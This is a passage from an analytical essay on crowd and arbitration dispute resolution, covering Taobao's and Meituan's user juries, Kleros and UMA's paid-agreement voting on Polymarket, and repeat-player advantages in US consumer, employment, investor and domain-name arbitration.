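A much better method was to check the first five votes and, if they split three to two, show the case only to experienced jurors from then on. This cut the effect of bias by 41 percent under one assumption and 71 percent under the other, without using more votes. Reserving the one-sided cases for beginners kept nearly all of the benefit and let them practise.

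These gains depend on experience itself reducing the bias, as the simulation assumes, and nobody has published a trial on live disputes. Taobao may have done something similar early on, since Alizila reports that the most senior jurors got the hardest cases, but it gives no results.

### Were the sellers wrong to complain?

The 2 percent figure is reassuring, but less so for sellers. Sellers won about 38 percent of the simulated cases. If all the bias favored buyers, sellers should have won about 40 percent, so they lost roughly one in nineteen of the disputes they should have won. In the real caseload, that would be some 13,000 disputes in twenty months, nearly all wrongly decided in the buyer's favor. This is the worst case in the main simulation, and the real number is probably lower.

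A bigger problem is that the method can only detect a bias that differs between buyers and sellers. If both groups are equally oversympathetic to whoever complains, β will be zero even though the jury is unfair. One juror, Li Qiang, told Alizila that buyers tended to get more votes because "there is almost always a reason for a complaint". He may well have been right about the cases he saw, but if he started with that assumption and seller jurors shared it, it would not show up in the data.

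Kwan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no correct answers to compare the verdicts with, so their study measures one bias but not how often the jury was right. They suggest comparing its verdicts with those of experts such as Taobao's own staff. Without that comparison, it is hard to assess the experienced jurors. In the simulation, jurors at the top level can handle 71 cases a day, a figure based on their real activity. At five minutes a case, that would take about six hours of unpaid reading, so these jurors were either very dedicated or not reading very closely.

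Sellers lost about six in ten disputes, but that doesn't show how well the juries decided either. Buyers chose which disputes to escalate, and presumably escalated more often when they had a good case.

According to Kwan and colleagues, the part of Alibaba that supplied the transaction disputes became concerned after complaints from sellers, including a charge of in-group bias. It cut the flow from 990 cases a day in December 2017 to 435 in January 2018, and withdrew this type of case altogether in February. Kwan and colleagues found no significant gap between buyer and seller jurors in those last two months, but the few sellers still voting were unusually experienced, and the gap reappeared after adjusting for that.

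The best-supported date for when the jury stopped hearing disputes between buyers and sellers is 2018. The case records stop there, and an undated editor's note on Alizila's article confirms that the programme no longer covers customer disputes. But Lin, relying on research from 2021, writes that Taobao's system broadly continues, and Liu writes that the main site was using juries widely by 2020. Both could be true of the jury as a whole, which also heard other kinds of case, such as complaints about abusive reviews.

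Even if an estimate of a 2 percent error rate had been available in 2018, it might not have saved the jury. Sellers could see that most jurors were buyers. They also knew that the buyer chose between the jury and customer service, while sellers had to take part to keep their shops. A low error rate does not answer these objections to who decides and who gets to choose. Panels with equal numbers of buyers and sellers might have partly answered them, but sellers cast only 15 percent of the votes, so Taobao would have needed many more seller jurors or a much smaller caseload.

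### Idle Fish, Xianghubao and Meituan

Alibaba had meanwhile set up a separate jury for its second-hand marketplace, Idle Fish (Xianyu), in 2016 according to Lin or 2017 according to Kwan and colleagues. Seventeen users with good scores from Alibaba's credit-rating service look at the evidence, and nine votes decide the case. About 5 million people qualified as jurors in 2018, when the jury reportedly settled more than half of the site's disputes. People on Idle Fish often both buy and sell, which should weaken the loyalties that caused trouble on Taobao, though no one seems to have measured this. Lin reports complaints about hasty votes and jurors who don't know enough about the goods.

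Chinese courts have been fairly respectful of these verdicts. Lin found 35 published judgments that mention the Idle Fish jury. In one from 2019, the judge treated the jury's vote as good evidence of how online shoppers trade and what they expect, and ruled the same way. This seems a sensible use of a jury, because seventeen ordinary users know what a buyer would understand by "lightly used", even if they are poorly placed to tell a real handbag from a good copy.

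Xianghubao, an Alibaba-affiliated scheme that ran from 2018 to 2022, used much larger juries. Its members shared the cost of each other's serious illnesses, and a member whose claim the scheme had refused could appeal to the rest. A verdict needed at least 1,000 votes, and panels often had 100,000 people or more. Jurors helped pay for the claims they judged, but each juror's share of a payout was tiny, so self-interest may not have mattered much. Jurors also received the investigator's statement, which typically explained why the scheme had refused the claim. The statement is an obvious source of anchoring, and a larger panel doesn't reduce it when everyone reads the same statement.

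Meituan, a food delivery company, has used juries since 2020 for much the same purpose as eBay India. A restaurant that considers a bad review unfair can appeal, and users vote on whether the review stays up. Sixth Tone's *Eat, Click, Judge* reports that over 6 million people have registered, most of them students. Jurors need a verified account and recent purchases, and have to get through five practice cases. If the vote is tied or fewer than 11 people take part, the platform decides the case. Miao Mingyu, a law professor, pointed out that Chinese law bars platforms from deleting customers' reviews, and that a user vote lets Meituan deal with unfair ones without breaking the law.

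Meituan's juries are made up of customers by design. If few restaurant owners serve on them, the test that Kwan and colleagues used on Taobao would not work on Meituan, because it needs jurors from both sides in the same case. The votes would then not reveal a sympathy for diners that the jurors shared.

The jurors have doubts. One user told Sixth Tone that people vote on the tone of the messages, or for whichever side is funnier. Li Yunyi, a recent recruit, noticed that couriers have no say in the disputes, though they are often at the centre of them. She also said she often felt she was guessing what the majority would think instead of making up her own mind, even though Meituan pays its jurors nothing beyond the occasional coupon.

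## What happens when jurors are paid to agree with each other?

Several blockchain projects pay jurors for the kind of guessing that Li Yunyi noticed in herself on Meituan. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers keep jointly. Some blockchains run smart contracts, which are programs that hold money and release it when a condition is met. A smart contract can check whether a payment has arrived, but it can't determine whether a jacket is wool. Someone has to judge that, and the projects' founders did not want a company to do it.

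The projects use anonymous strangers as jurors and pay them for agreeing with each other, because a program can easily check agreement but nobody can check the jurors' honesty.

### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not talk beforehand. Any place would do if both chose it. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, the choice people expect each other to make when they must agree without talking.

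Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed using focal points to find out facts. Lesaege, George and Ast (2021), in *Kleros Long Paper v2.0.2*, illustrate his idea with the question of whether it rained in Paris this morning. Everyone who holds a certain coin votes in secret. Voters in the majority then gain coins equal to 10 percent of their holdings, and the rest lose 10 percent of theirs. The truth is the more natural guess about how others will vote, although the voters could all lie if each had some reason to expect the same lie from the others.

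The natural answer depends on who is guessing. Schelling's respondents lived in New Haven, and trains from there arrive at Grand Central. In *Guessing Is Not Judging*, the Oxford legal scholars Horst Eidenmueller and Hochgürtel pose a similar puzzle and suggest that many people would choose Times Square.

### How Kleros decides a case

Kleros is probably the best-known project that applies this idea to disputes. Suppose the jacket buyer had put her $80 into a smart contract that named Kleros as the arbitrator. The procedure that Lesaege and his co-authors at Kleros designed has four steps.

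Would-be jurors choose a court that suits their skills and stake PNK, Kleros's token, in it. In the paper's example, a software developer in Nairobi stakes 2,000 PNK in a court for disputes about websites.

Kleros then draws jurors at random, often three. People who have staked more tokens are more likely to be drawn, and someone drawn twice gets two votes. If each account had one vote instead, a cheat could split his tokens among a hundred accounts and pose as a hundred people. The 2021 design also included plans for courts that would check that each juror is a distinct human and give each juror one vote.

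The jurors read the evidence and vote in secret. Each submits a scrambled version of her vote, which binds her but which nobody else can read. After voting closes, she reveals the original, and the smart contract checks that the two match. A juror who never reveals her vote loses at least as much as one who voted with the minority, so she can't limit her losses by backing out of a case that looks risky.

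Finally, the contract pays the winning party and the jurors. Jurors who voted for the losing side forfeit the part of their stake that was at risk, and each of the others receives:

(fees + forfeited stakes) ÷ number of jurors who voted for the winner

"The winner" here means the side that wins after any appeal. Suppose three jurors each have a fee of 5 and a stake of 10, and two of them vote for the seller. If a later panel reverses the decision, the juror who sided with the buyer collects all three fees and both forfeited stakes, 35 in total. Lesaege and colleagues call this the "lone voice of reason" effect.

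Kleros has handled few cases. Its project update for 2026 reports nearly 120 for an Argentine fintech company called Lemon, about 15 for the consumer office of the city of Junín, and three in a pilot supported by the Supreme Court of Mendoza. Its busiest application may be a court that checks entries in public lists, which had heard 508 disputes, fewer than Taobao's jury could get in a day.

### What the payments reward

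Take a juror who thinks the buyer is right but expects the majority to side with the seller, with probability 0.7. Her fee is 5 and she has 10 at risk. Leaving forfeited stakes aside for a moment, she can expect:

- from voting for the seller: 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 10 = 0.5
- from voting for the buyer: 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 10 = −5.5

Neither line includes her own opinion of the case. If q is the chance that the seller wins, voting for him earns her (2q − 1) × (fee + stake) more on average than voting against him, which is 6 here. So she does best by voting for whichever side she thinks will win, and honest dissent costs her more when the stake is larger.

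Forfeited stakes make jury duty a better deal in unclear cases than these simple numbers suggest. On those numbers, a juror needs to be more than two-thirds sure of the majority before she expects to earn anything. But the forfeited stakes go to the other jurors, so if nobody appeals, the three jurors together always take home the full 15 in fees. When all three votes are effectively coin tosses, each juror still expects 5 on average, but she gains 12.5 half the time, gains 5 a quarter of the time, and loses 10 a quarter of the time. That risk might well put off cautious people, whom Kleros needs as jurors.

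In many cases, the truth is still a juror's best guess at how the majority will vote. When she knows nothing about her colleagues except that they are reading the same file, her own opinion is the best evidence she has of theirs. If the listing says "100% wool" and the label in the photo says "100% polyester", she can vote for the buyer and expect most of the others to do the same.

This stops working when she knows something that the others don't. Suppose she works in textiles and can see from the weave that the jacket is polyester, but the seller has submitted an official-looking wool certificate. She expects the other two jurors to believe the certificate, so the payments favour a vote for the seller. Kleros has specialised courts to attract people with her expertise, but its payments give her a reason to ignore what she knows unless she expects her colleagues, or a later panel, to be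 equally expert. It also stops working when she knows something about the others, for instance that they nearly always believe buyers.

Paying jurors to agree also makes their agreement weaker evidence of good judgment. Taobao's experienced jurors agreed with the majority more often, which was some evidence that they judged better. On Kleros, the same pattern could just mean that jurors had become better at guessing how others would vote.

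### A bribe that costs nothing

A scheme that pays for agreement is open to an unusual kind of bribe. Buterin described it in 2015 and credited it to the computer scientist Andrew Miller. The seller publicly promises each juror: "If you vote for me and I lose, I will pay you 16." The juror's payoffs, again without forfeited stakes, become:

| Her vote | If the buyer wins | If the seller wins |
|---|---|---|
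| For the buyer | 5 | −10 |
| For the seller, without the bribe | −10 | 5 |
| For the seller, with the bribe | 6 | 5 |

With the bribe, a juror earns more by voting for the seller, whoever wins. If all three jurors realize this, they all vote for the seller, he wins, and he owes them nothing. This is the "p plus epsilon" attack, where p is what a juror would give up by voting with the losing side, here 15, and epsilon is the small amount added to make voting for the seller pay more, here 1.

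Secret voting doesn't prevent bribery, because the votes become public afterwards. The seller can even put the money in a smart contract that pays automatically, so the jurors don't have to trust him.

An appeal is a better defence. If the buyer appeals and a later panel finds for her, the three bribed jurors have voted for the losing side and the seller owes them 48. He therefore has to corrupt the final panel as well, or persuade jurors that he can. Some jurors would also refuse on principle, but a scheme promoted as working among selfish strangers shouldn't have to rely on that.

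### How UMA settles bets on Polymarket

The largest test of paid agreement involves bets on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade shares in the answer to a question, such as whether a politician will resign by June. Each share pays $1 if its answer is right and nothing otherwise. Polymarket's international platform mostly relies on Universal Market Access (UMA), a separate blockchain project, to determine which answer is right.

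On UMA, a proposed answer stands unless someone challenges it. The proposer posts a bond, which Polymarket Guide's *UMA Oracle* puts at $750, and gets it back plus $2 if nobody challenges the answer. On the $2 alone, proposing is worthwhile only for someone more than 99.7 percent sure of being right. After two challenges, the question goes to the people who hold UMA's token, according to The Defiant, a news site about crypto finance. They vote in proportion to the tokens they hold. Voters on the winning side earn a reward and the others pay a penalty, much as on Kleros, but voters choose which questions to vote on instead of being drawn at random.

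Few markets are disputed. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026), which also tested whether AI models could reproduce UMA's decisions, found 558 disputed events among the 140,582 that Polymarket had listed by October 2025. That is about 0.4 percent, but $972 million had been traded on them. The number of disputes has since grown quickly. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reported more than 1,150 in 2026 by mid-May, already exceeding the total for 2025.

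### A suit, a peace deal and 32 bitcoins

The best-known dispute was over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had worn a suit in public between 22 May and 30 June 2025, which traders had bet on. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Wen and colleagues recount that some traders called this a suit, while others objected that the pieces didn't match or that he wore no tie. UMA's voters settled on "No". According to Protos' *Crypto traders ‘talking to lawyers’ over Polymarket’s Zelenskyy suit bet*, the market had drawn $242 million, and many users called the result manipulation by a handful of large token holders. UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur denied any manipulation.

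Both sides could be sincere, because the question has no obvious answer. But a voter who wants the reward needs to predict what the other voters, especially the big ones, will call a suit, and she can do that without deciding for herself what a suit is.

A year later, Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that traders were disputing whether an interim agreement with Iran counted as the "permanent" peace the contract required.

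Polymarket can also influence the vote. In one market, people bet on whether Strategy, a company that holds a lot of bitcoin, would sell any by the end of May 2026. Strategy disclosed in an official filing that it had sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May, but the market resolved to "No". The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that the traders sued on 3 July. According to The Defiant, they allege breach of contract and deceptive practices, and want the $1 a share that a "Yes" would have paid.

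Polymarket had published a clarification of that market on 1 June, before the token holders voted. Few focal points could be stronger than an official statement from the platform. Voters who want to be in the majority have a strong incentive to follow it even if they disagree, and when they do, their vote is a weak check on the platform. Voters don't always get such a statement in time. In 2024 UMA's voters ruled on whether Barron Trump had been involved in creating a crypto token, and Polymarket declared afterwards that they had got it wrong, according to The Block's *Polymarket contradicts UMA’s resolution on Barron Trump's involvement with DJT token*.

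### Who casts the votes?

Nine wallets, or crypto accounts, held about half of all the UMA tokens used to vote on Polymarket disputes, according to a Bloomberg finding quoted in DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*. The true concentration could be higher, since one person can own several wallets, or lower, if some wallets vote on behalf of many owners.

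A Wall Street Journal investigation, *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026), reached a similar result. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes. The newspaper also linked at least 60 percent of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the answer.

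That fifth includes every dispute in which at least one voter had bet on the outcome, however small the bet. The real share is probably higher, because reporters could count only the bets they could trace, and voters can hide a bet by using a different wallet. It is unknown how often a voter with a bet changed the result.

An earlier analysis by DL News found that prominent members of one chat group had won thousands of dollars on disputed markets and rarely lost. One of them, who was among the ten biggest winners in seven such markets, denied any wrongdoing. The pattern would fit manipulation, but skilled traders who read the rules carefully would also rarely lose.

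Some voters see no problem with voting on markets in which they hold a position. One of them, known as "Scout", was removed from UMA.rocks, a group of UMA voters, over allegations of market manipulation. He told the Wall Street Journal that he regularly voted on such markets, and that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". He is partly right, because people with money on a question have often studied it closely, and a random token holder has little reason to. But courts have long dealt with this by letting interested people give evidence and argue, but not vote.

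### What have UMA and Polymarket changed?

UMA now lets only approved parties propose an answer to a Polymarket question, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*. This should prevent some careless or opportunistic proposals, and therefore some disputes, but it doesn't change who votes once a dispute has begun.

Polymarket has also taken some questions away from the voters. It uses an automatic price feed to settle bets on whether a price will go up or down, which works because prices need no interpretation. On its separate American platform, its staff decide whether the conditions of a bet are met, according to Polymarket Guide's *What is an Oracle?*. Polymarket's rival Kalshi also handles disputes internally.

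None of this changes the token vote on the international platform. In May 2026 Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, called the process "messy" and indicated that improvements were coming. Chepkova writes that handing disputes to outsiders helped Polymarket argue that it was a decentralised offshore system beyond the reach of the US derivatives regulator. That may be why the company tolerated a messy process. Meituan's juries have a similar legal use.

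### Pay, power and interest

Critics of UMA tend to combine three complaints: it pays voters to agree, a few wallets hold most of the votes, and some voters have bet on the answer. These are separate problems, and fixing one would not fix the others. If UMA paid everyone a flat fee, the nine wallets would still have half the votes. If it gave each person one vote, some voters would still have bet on the answer. And a ban on voting by bettors, even if anyone could enforce it against anonymous wallets, would leave the remaining voters guessing each other's answers.

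A comparison with Taobao's jury shows how much of this is a matter of design.

| | Taobao | Kleros | UMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hears a case | A random set of volunteers | A random draw, weighted by stake | Any token holder who chooses to vote |
| Votes | One per juror | One each time the draw picks a juror | In proportion to tokens |
| Reward | The same however a juror votes | Depends on matching the final ruling | Depends on matching the majority |

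The faults make each other worse. Suppose one voter holds 40 percent of the tokens voting on a question, and everybody knows that this voter favours "No". "No" then needs just over a sixth of the other votes to win. Voters with few tokens who want the reward therefore have reason to vote "No" too, and if they do, the large holder decides the question with a minority of the tokens.

A bet on the answer similarly matters most when votes are concentrated. If ten thousand people had equal votes, a trader with $100,000 on "No" could hardly change the result with her one vote, so she might as well vote for the answer she expects to win. With 20 percent of the votes, she can often decide a close question, and the $100,000 will probably outweigh any penalty for voting with the minority.

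Random selection seems the most useful remedy on this list. A large holder would still get more votes, but she would find it much harder to vote in the one dispute she has bet on. UMA could in principle adopt it, but nine wallets hold half the voting tokens, so a draw weighted by tokens would keep picking the same few.

### Is guessing the majority a kind of judging?

In *Guessing Is Not Judging* (June 2026), Eidenmueller and Hochgürtel object to paying jurors to agree, even when votes are spread widely and no juror has a bet on the outcome. They also argue that decisions by Kleros and UMA are not arbitration awards, which matters because courts in more than 170 countries and territories enforce foreign awards under the New York Convention. Kleros maintains that its process can fit within legally binding arbitration.

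They first dispute the claim that jurors will converge on the honest answer. They think most disputes have no focal point, because the parties would have settled if the answer were obvious. Fairness can't serve as one either, since the parties often disagree about what is fair. Where jurors do converge, it may be on a shared prejudice or misconception, which they call a "phony focal point". If jurors believe that most other jurors distrust foreign sellers, even those who don't share that distrust have a reason to vote against foreign sellers.

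The point about phony focal points seems right, and it is the most serious one for anyone who wants to learn from such votes. The claim that most disputes have no focal point is much weaker. People often refuse to settle clear cases because they already have the money or hope the other side will give up. Jurors in the Taobao simulations were also frequently unanimous with no financial reason to agree, so many ordinary consumer disputes apparently do have an answer that most people see.

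Eidenmueller and Hochgürtel then argue that even a perfectly accurate crowd would not be judging. An arbitrator looks for the answer that the facts and the rules best support, while a Kleros juror looks for the answer that the other jurors will support, and she can be right just because she knows her colleagues. Arbitrators also argue with each other, or at least write down their reasons, which the losing party can examine. Kleros hides the votes, and its jurors don't need to persuade anyone.

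Kleros pays jurors to predict how other jurors will vote. Judges and arbitrators also guess at how others will see their decisions. A trial judge who dislikes being overturned will think about what the appeal court would say, and an arbitrator who wants more work may consider how a decision will look to future clients. But under the rules of their jobs, they are supposed to resist these temptations.

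Kleros's own mathematics supports this reading. Lesaege and colleagues analyze a planned version of the system in which jurors rank several possible outcomes. They prove that if a juror believes her vote won't affect the result or the other votes, she can do no better than to rank the outcomes by their chance of winning. The merits of the case matter only as far as they help her estimate those chances.

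Their defence is more modest than Kleros's slogans about honesty and fairness. They accept that many disputes have no single obvious answer, but note that some answers were still likelier than others in Schelling's experiments. They add that honest jurors will sometimes lose money, and that the system works as long as they earn more than they lose overall. Eidenmueller and Hochgürtel call the first part of this defence a mere assertion. The second part is fairly plausible, but it explains only why people might keep serving as jurors and doesn't show that their verdicts are correct.

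### Lower penalties for unclear cases

Kleros has been working on unclear cases through peer prediction, a family of methods that pay people by comparing their answers with other people's when nobody can check the answers directly. The crudest version pays jurors for voting with the majority. More careful versions try to reward agreement that jurors could not have reached without studying the case. If buyers win 80 percent of cases, for example, a juror who always votes for the buyer will often be in the majority without opening a file, and a better formula would pay her little or nothing for it.

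Kleros is studying a version that varies how much a juror can lose. She risks less of her stake when the other jurors' evaluations suggest that a case is unclear, but the penalty stays high when the case is straightforward. Kleros says its results suggest this can be fairer to cautious jurors without making the system less secure, and that it could add the method to the new version of its court.

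The earlier example roughly illustrates the effect of a smaller penalty. If the juror who believed the buyer had only 2 at risk instead of 10, she would expect to earn 0.1 from voting for the buyer and 2.9 from voting for the seller. She would no longer expect to lose money by voting honestly, but she would still expect to earn more by voting against her own judgment. The smaller penalty would also make the seller's bribe cheaper. He would have to promise each juror only a little more than 7, instead of more than 15, and jurors are presumably easiest to tempt in unclear cases.

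The same problem would affect a developer who used jurors' votes as training labels. When jurors vote for a reward like UMA's or Kleros's, their votes record what they expected the crowd to say, so a model trained on them would learn to predict the crowd, including any false focal points. The developer can avoid this by paying jurors a flat fee and including some cases that trusted experts have already decided, to catch anyone who votes without reading. Kleros can't easily do the same, because its founders built it for people who don't want to trust an expert.

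## Do parties who come back often win more, and why?

Companies with many arbitration cases win more of them, but perhaps not because they come back. Galanter argued that repeat players gain by pursuing favourable rules, but his 1974 article also predicted that richer parties would generally do better, as the later commentary *The Two Motifs of “Why the ‘Haves’ Come Out Ahead”* points out. The companies with the most cases are usually large, so a high win rate fits both explanations. Twenty-five years after Galanter's article, *A Classic at 25* concluded that nobody had yet shown that being a repeat player mattered in litigation.

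Arbitration is a better place to look for an advantage to returning parties. Unlike salaried judges, arbitrators are paid only when they are chosen, so they may have a reason to please parties who will be choosing again. California also requires arbitration providers to publish the company's name, the arbitrator's name and the result of their consumer and employment cases, so researchers can count how often returning companies win.

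### Counting who wins

Amsler's (1997) *Employment Arbitration*, published under the name Bingham, was the first influential count of how often repeat players win. It covered 270 awards from 1993 and 1994 and treated an employer as a repeat player if it appeared in more than one of them. Employees won 71 percent of their cases against employers that appeared only once and 16 percent against repeat players, according to *Employment Arbitration After the Revolution* (Horton and Chandrasekher, 2016).

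According to Amsler's abstract, employees who won recovered 48 percent of their claims from one-shot employers and 11 percent from repeat players. Horton and Chandrasekher present the same two numbers as averages for all employees, including those who lost. If that is correct, winners recovered about two-thirds of their claims from both kinds of employer, and the difference came entirely from how often employees won.

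The kind of claim probably explains part of the gap. Many cases against repeat employers relied on a personnel manual, which gives the employer more rights than an individually negotiated contract does. An executive with a written promise of severance pay has an easier case than a clerk with a handbook, whoever the employer is. In a companion study of similar size, Amsler found that employees won 13 of 61 cases based on a manual and 75 of 109 based on a negotiated contract.

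Colvin's *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (2011) largely avoided this problem by using only cases that arose under procedures the employer had drafted. It covers 1,213 awards from the American Arbitration Association (the AAA of AAA-ICDR). Horton and Chandrasekher used the association's later records to study consumers in *After the Revolution* (2015) and employees in a 2016 article. All these studies count any award of $1 or more as a win.

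| Study | Awards | Claimants' win rate against one-shot companies | Against repeat players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsler, employees, 1993–94 | 270 | 71% | 16% |
| Colvin, employees, 2003–07 | 1,213 | 32% | 17% |
| Horton and Chandrasekher, consumers, 2009–13 | 1,407 | 42% | 31% |
| Horton and Chandrasekher, employees, 2009–13 | 1,082 | 23% | 16% |

Claimants do worse against repeat players in every row, but the gap falls from 55 points to 7. The well-known early numbers don't reliably show how large the effect is.

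### Six companies

In their consumer study, Horton and Chandrasekher sorted companies by how often they appeared in the association's records, because calling every company with two cases a repeat player would group a small builder with Citibank. After controlling for claim size, hearing type and the consumer's lawyer, they found that companies with up to 127 cases did no better than one-shot companies.

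Above that level, a consumer's odds of winning were 79 percent lower against companies with 128 to 276 cases than against a one-shot company, and 94 percent lower against companies with more. The statistical model gives odds, the ratio of wins to losses, although the article describes these figures as reductions in probability. For a consumer with a 42 percent chance of winning against a one-shot company, they imply a chance of about 13 percent against the first group and 4 percent against the second. The same calculation for employees gives a smaller fall, from 23 percent to about 11 percent.

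These consumer results rest on only six companies: AT&T, American Express Centurion, Discover Bank, Sallie Mae, AT&T Mobility and Citibank. Lawyers had also filed a burst of claims against AT&T Mobility, each for $10,000, and claims that similar may well succeed or fail together. The six companies clearly won a lot, but something else they have in common, rather than their frequent arbitration, could explain why.

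### Weak claims, friendly arbitrators or strong companies?

A company that settles every case it expects to lose will win most of the others, even before a fair arbitrator. If this explained the gap, companies that arbitrate most often should settle more often. But the employers that arbitrated most often ended 68 percent of their cases before an award, compared with 74 percent for employers that appeared only once. Among consumer cases, Horton and Chandrasekher found no significant difference once they left out the burst of claims against AT&T Mobility. These results count against the simplest version of the explanation, but they don't show which cases the companies settled. An experienced company could settle fewer cases but choose them better. A large employer may also have an internal complaints procedure that resolves strong claims before anyone files for arbitration.

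A more troubling possibility is that arbitrators favour companies that might hire them again. Colvin found that employees won 12 percent of cases in which the employer appeared before the same arbitrator more than once, and 23 percent of the rest. Critics of Amsler's earlier work had objected that an arbitrator can't know at the first meeting that there will be a second, but Colvin got the same win rates when he stopped counting first meetings as repeat cases.

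Horton and Chandrasekher think that meeting the same arbitrator again does not itself help a company. Companies that arbitrate constantly are bound to meet the same arbitrators again. In their consumer data, the six companies that arbitrated most often accounted for 23 percent of awards but 64 percent of repeat meetings. Once they separated companies by number of cases, a previous meeting made no significant difference, and the same was true for employees. However, Colvin and Gough (2015) analysed 2,802 employment awards and again found that employers did better with an arbitrator they had used before, so the question remains disputed.

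Comparing an arbitrator's first and later meetings with a company is a weak test of her motives. An arbitrator who wants work from companies in general has a reason to favour all of them, including those she has never met. If she does, the comparison will show no difference between first and later meetings.

The remaining explanation is the companies' own skill at arbitration, which Horton and Chandrasekher considered the most plausible in 2015. Consumers' win rate against the most frequent players had fallen from 14 percent in 2010 to 3 percent in 2013, as if the companies were learning. Verizon and Wells Fargo, which could presumably afford equally good lawyers, had fewer cases and no measurable advantage.

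Chandrasekher and Horton later used 4,570 consumer awards to test whether companies win more because they gain experience in the forum. If experience matters, a company should do better in its two-hundredth case than in its fifth, whereas a company with some other advantage should do well from the start. They changed their view because the results fit the company's own characteristics better than its experience, according to the abstract reproduced in Public Citizen's *Chanrasekhar & Horton paper examines the source of the repeat player effect*.

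It doesn't specify the characteristics, which might include better lawyers, better records or more favourable contract terms. A company might also be in a line of business that attracts weak claims, in which case its high win rate would not be unfair.

### Choosing the arbitrator

Investors' disputes with their brokers provide a much clearer test of how companies benefit from choosing arbitrators. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which runs the arbitrations, randomly selects a list of possible arbitrators. From 2007, each side could strike four of the ten names on a list and rank the rest. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) studied about 5,000 of these disputes from 1998 to 2019.

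They first measured how generous each arbitrator was compared with others who decided similar allegations in the same area at the same time. An arbitrator who was one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of what the investor claimed. On the median claim of $240,000, that is $33,600.

When Egan and colleagues added the arbitrator's identity to their model, the share of variation in awards it explained rose from 19 to 55 percent. This overstates the arbitrators' influence, because a model with thousands of arbitrators will fit some of the data by chance. When they shuffled the arbitrators at random, the share reached 37 percent, so chance accounts for only about half of the increase.

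They then looked at which arbitrators were chosen. If both sides know the arbitrators equally well, each strikes the ones the other prefers, so being friendly to one side doesn't help an arbitrator get chosen. In the 536 cases where the researchers could see the complete lists, arbitrators who gave below-average awards were about 50 percent more likely to be chosen than those who gave above-average awards.

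The pattern is weaker in the full sample, where the lists were not available. There, an arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry heard about 8.5 percent more cases. On the observed lists, the same difference raised the chance of selection by 33 percent.

Brokerage firms seem to have an advantage because they know more about the arbitrators. They reportedly keep private rankings of them, while most investors have never seen any of the names. Investors who hired a lawyer specialising in these cases got arbitrators whose typical awards were 8 points higher than those of the arbitrators who heard investors without a lawyer. Before 2007 each side could strike as many names as it liked. When FINRA limited each side to four strikes, the firms' advantage fell by more than half.

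In a smaller example, five arbitrators would award 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 percent of a claim. If the firm and the investor both know this, the firm strikes the two who would award the most, the investor strikes the two who would award the least, and the arbitrator who would award 50 percent hears the case. If only the firm knows, it strikes the same two, and the investor then strikes two of the remaining three at random. The award is equally likely to be 30, 40 or 50 percent, which averages 40 percent. Choosing one of the five arbitrators at random would give her 50 percent on average.

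The arbitrator at 60 also notices that she never gets work. If she moves to 45, the firm will strike 50 and 70 instead, and she has a one-in-three chance of the case. The uninformed investor's average drops to about 38 percent. The arbitrator at 50 now gets no work and has the same reason to move. Even an investor who knows all the arbitrators can no longer get 50, because careful striking on both sides leaves the arbitrator at 45.

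Egan and colleagues built a model of this competition, in which an arbitrator weighs her fee against her discomfort at departing from what she thinks is fair:

expected payoff = chance of selection × (fee − θ × |award − fair award|)

Here θ (theta) measures how much an arbitrator minds lowering an award. It is set to match a rise of about 5 points in awards after the 2007 limit on strikes. That value implies that an arbitrator would cut an award by one percentage point of the claim for an extra $100. If θ were zero, all arbitrators would agree perfectly on the lowest possible award, so consistency among adjudicators does not prove that they are fair.

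By the model's estimates, arbitrators would award 61 percent of claims on average if they followed only their own sense of fairness. Competition for work lowers this to about 57.5 percent, and the firms' better-informed strikes lower it further, to the 53 percent that investors actually got. The difference of 8 points is worth $60,000 on the average claim, and competition accounts for roughly 40 percent of it. On the median claim, the difference would be about $19,000, because a few very large claims raise the average.

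These last figures depend on the model more than the findings about the lists do. The model assumes that investors strike blindly, which is too pessimistic for those with specialist lawyers. It also uses the arbitrators' beliefs as the standard of fairness, and those beliefs could be wrong. An earlier study, *Attorneys as Arbitrators* (Choi, Fisch and Pritchard, 2010), found that arbitrators who represented brokerage firms in other cases awarded investors significantly less, while those who represented investors showed no significant difference. Some of the lawyers who represented brokerage firms may sincerely believe that most investors' complaints are weak.

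Still, the model is a useful warning that some reforms could hurt investors. Doubling arbitrators' pay would lower awards by 6 points, because arbitrators would compete harder for the work. Letting each side strike six names instead of four would also lower them by 6 points. If investors were well informed, both changes would bring awards closer to the middle. Giving neither side a say would help uninformed investors, and Taobao did this by assigning jurors at random.

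### Choosing the whole institution

In disputes over web addresses, the complainant can also choose the provider. Under a policy from 1999, a trademark owner who thinks someone has registered its name in bad faith picks one of several approved bodies to hear the complaint, so these bodies have a reason to compete for trademark owners.

The Canadian law professor Michael Geist compared how often complainants won at different providers in *Fair.com?* (2001). They won about 82 percent of cases at the World Intellectual Property Organization and 83 percent at the National Arbitration Forum, the two largest providers, but about 63 percent at eResolution, a small competitor that closed later that year. Complainants won about 83 percent of cases before a single panelist, whom the provider appoints, and about 60 percent before panels of three, which the parties have more influence in choosing.

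Defenders of the system replied that many people who register disputed web addresses never answer the complaint. Those cases usually go to a single panelist, and the complainant nearly always wins. This is a serious objection to comparing single-member and three-member panels, since anyone who requests and pays for three panelists probably has a defence. Uncontested cases could also explain differences between providers, if some providers attracted more of them.

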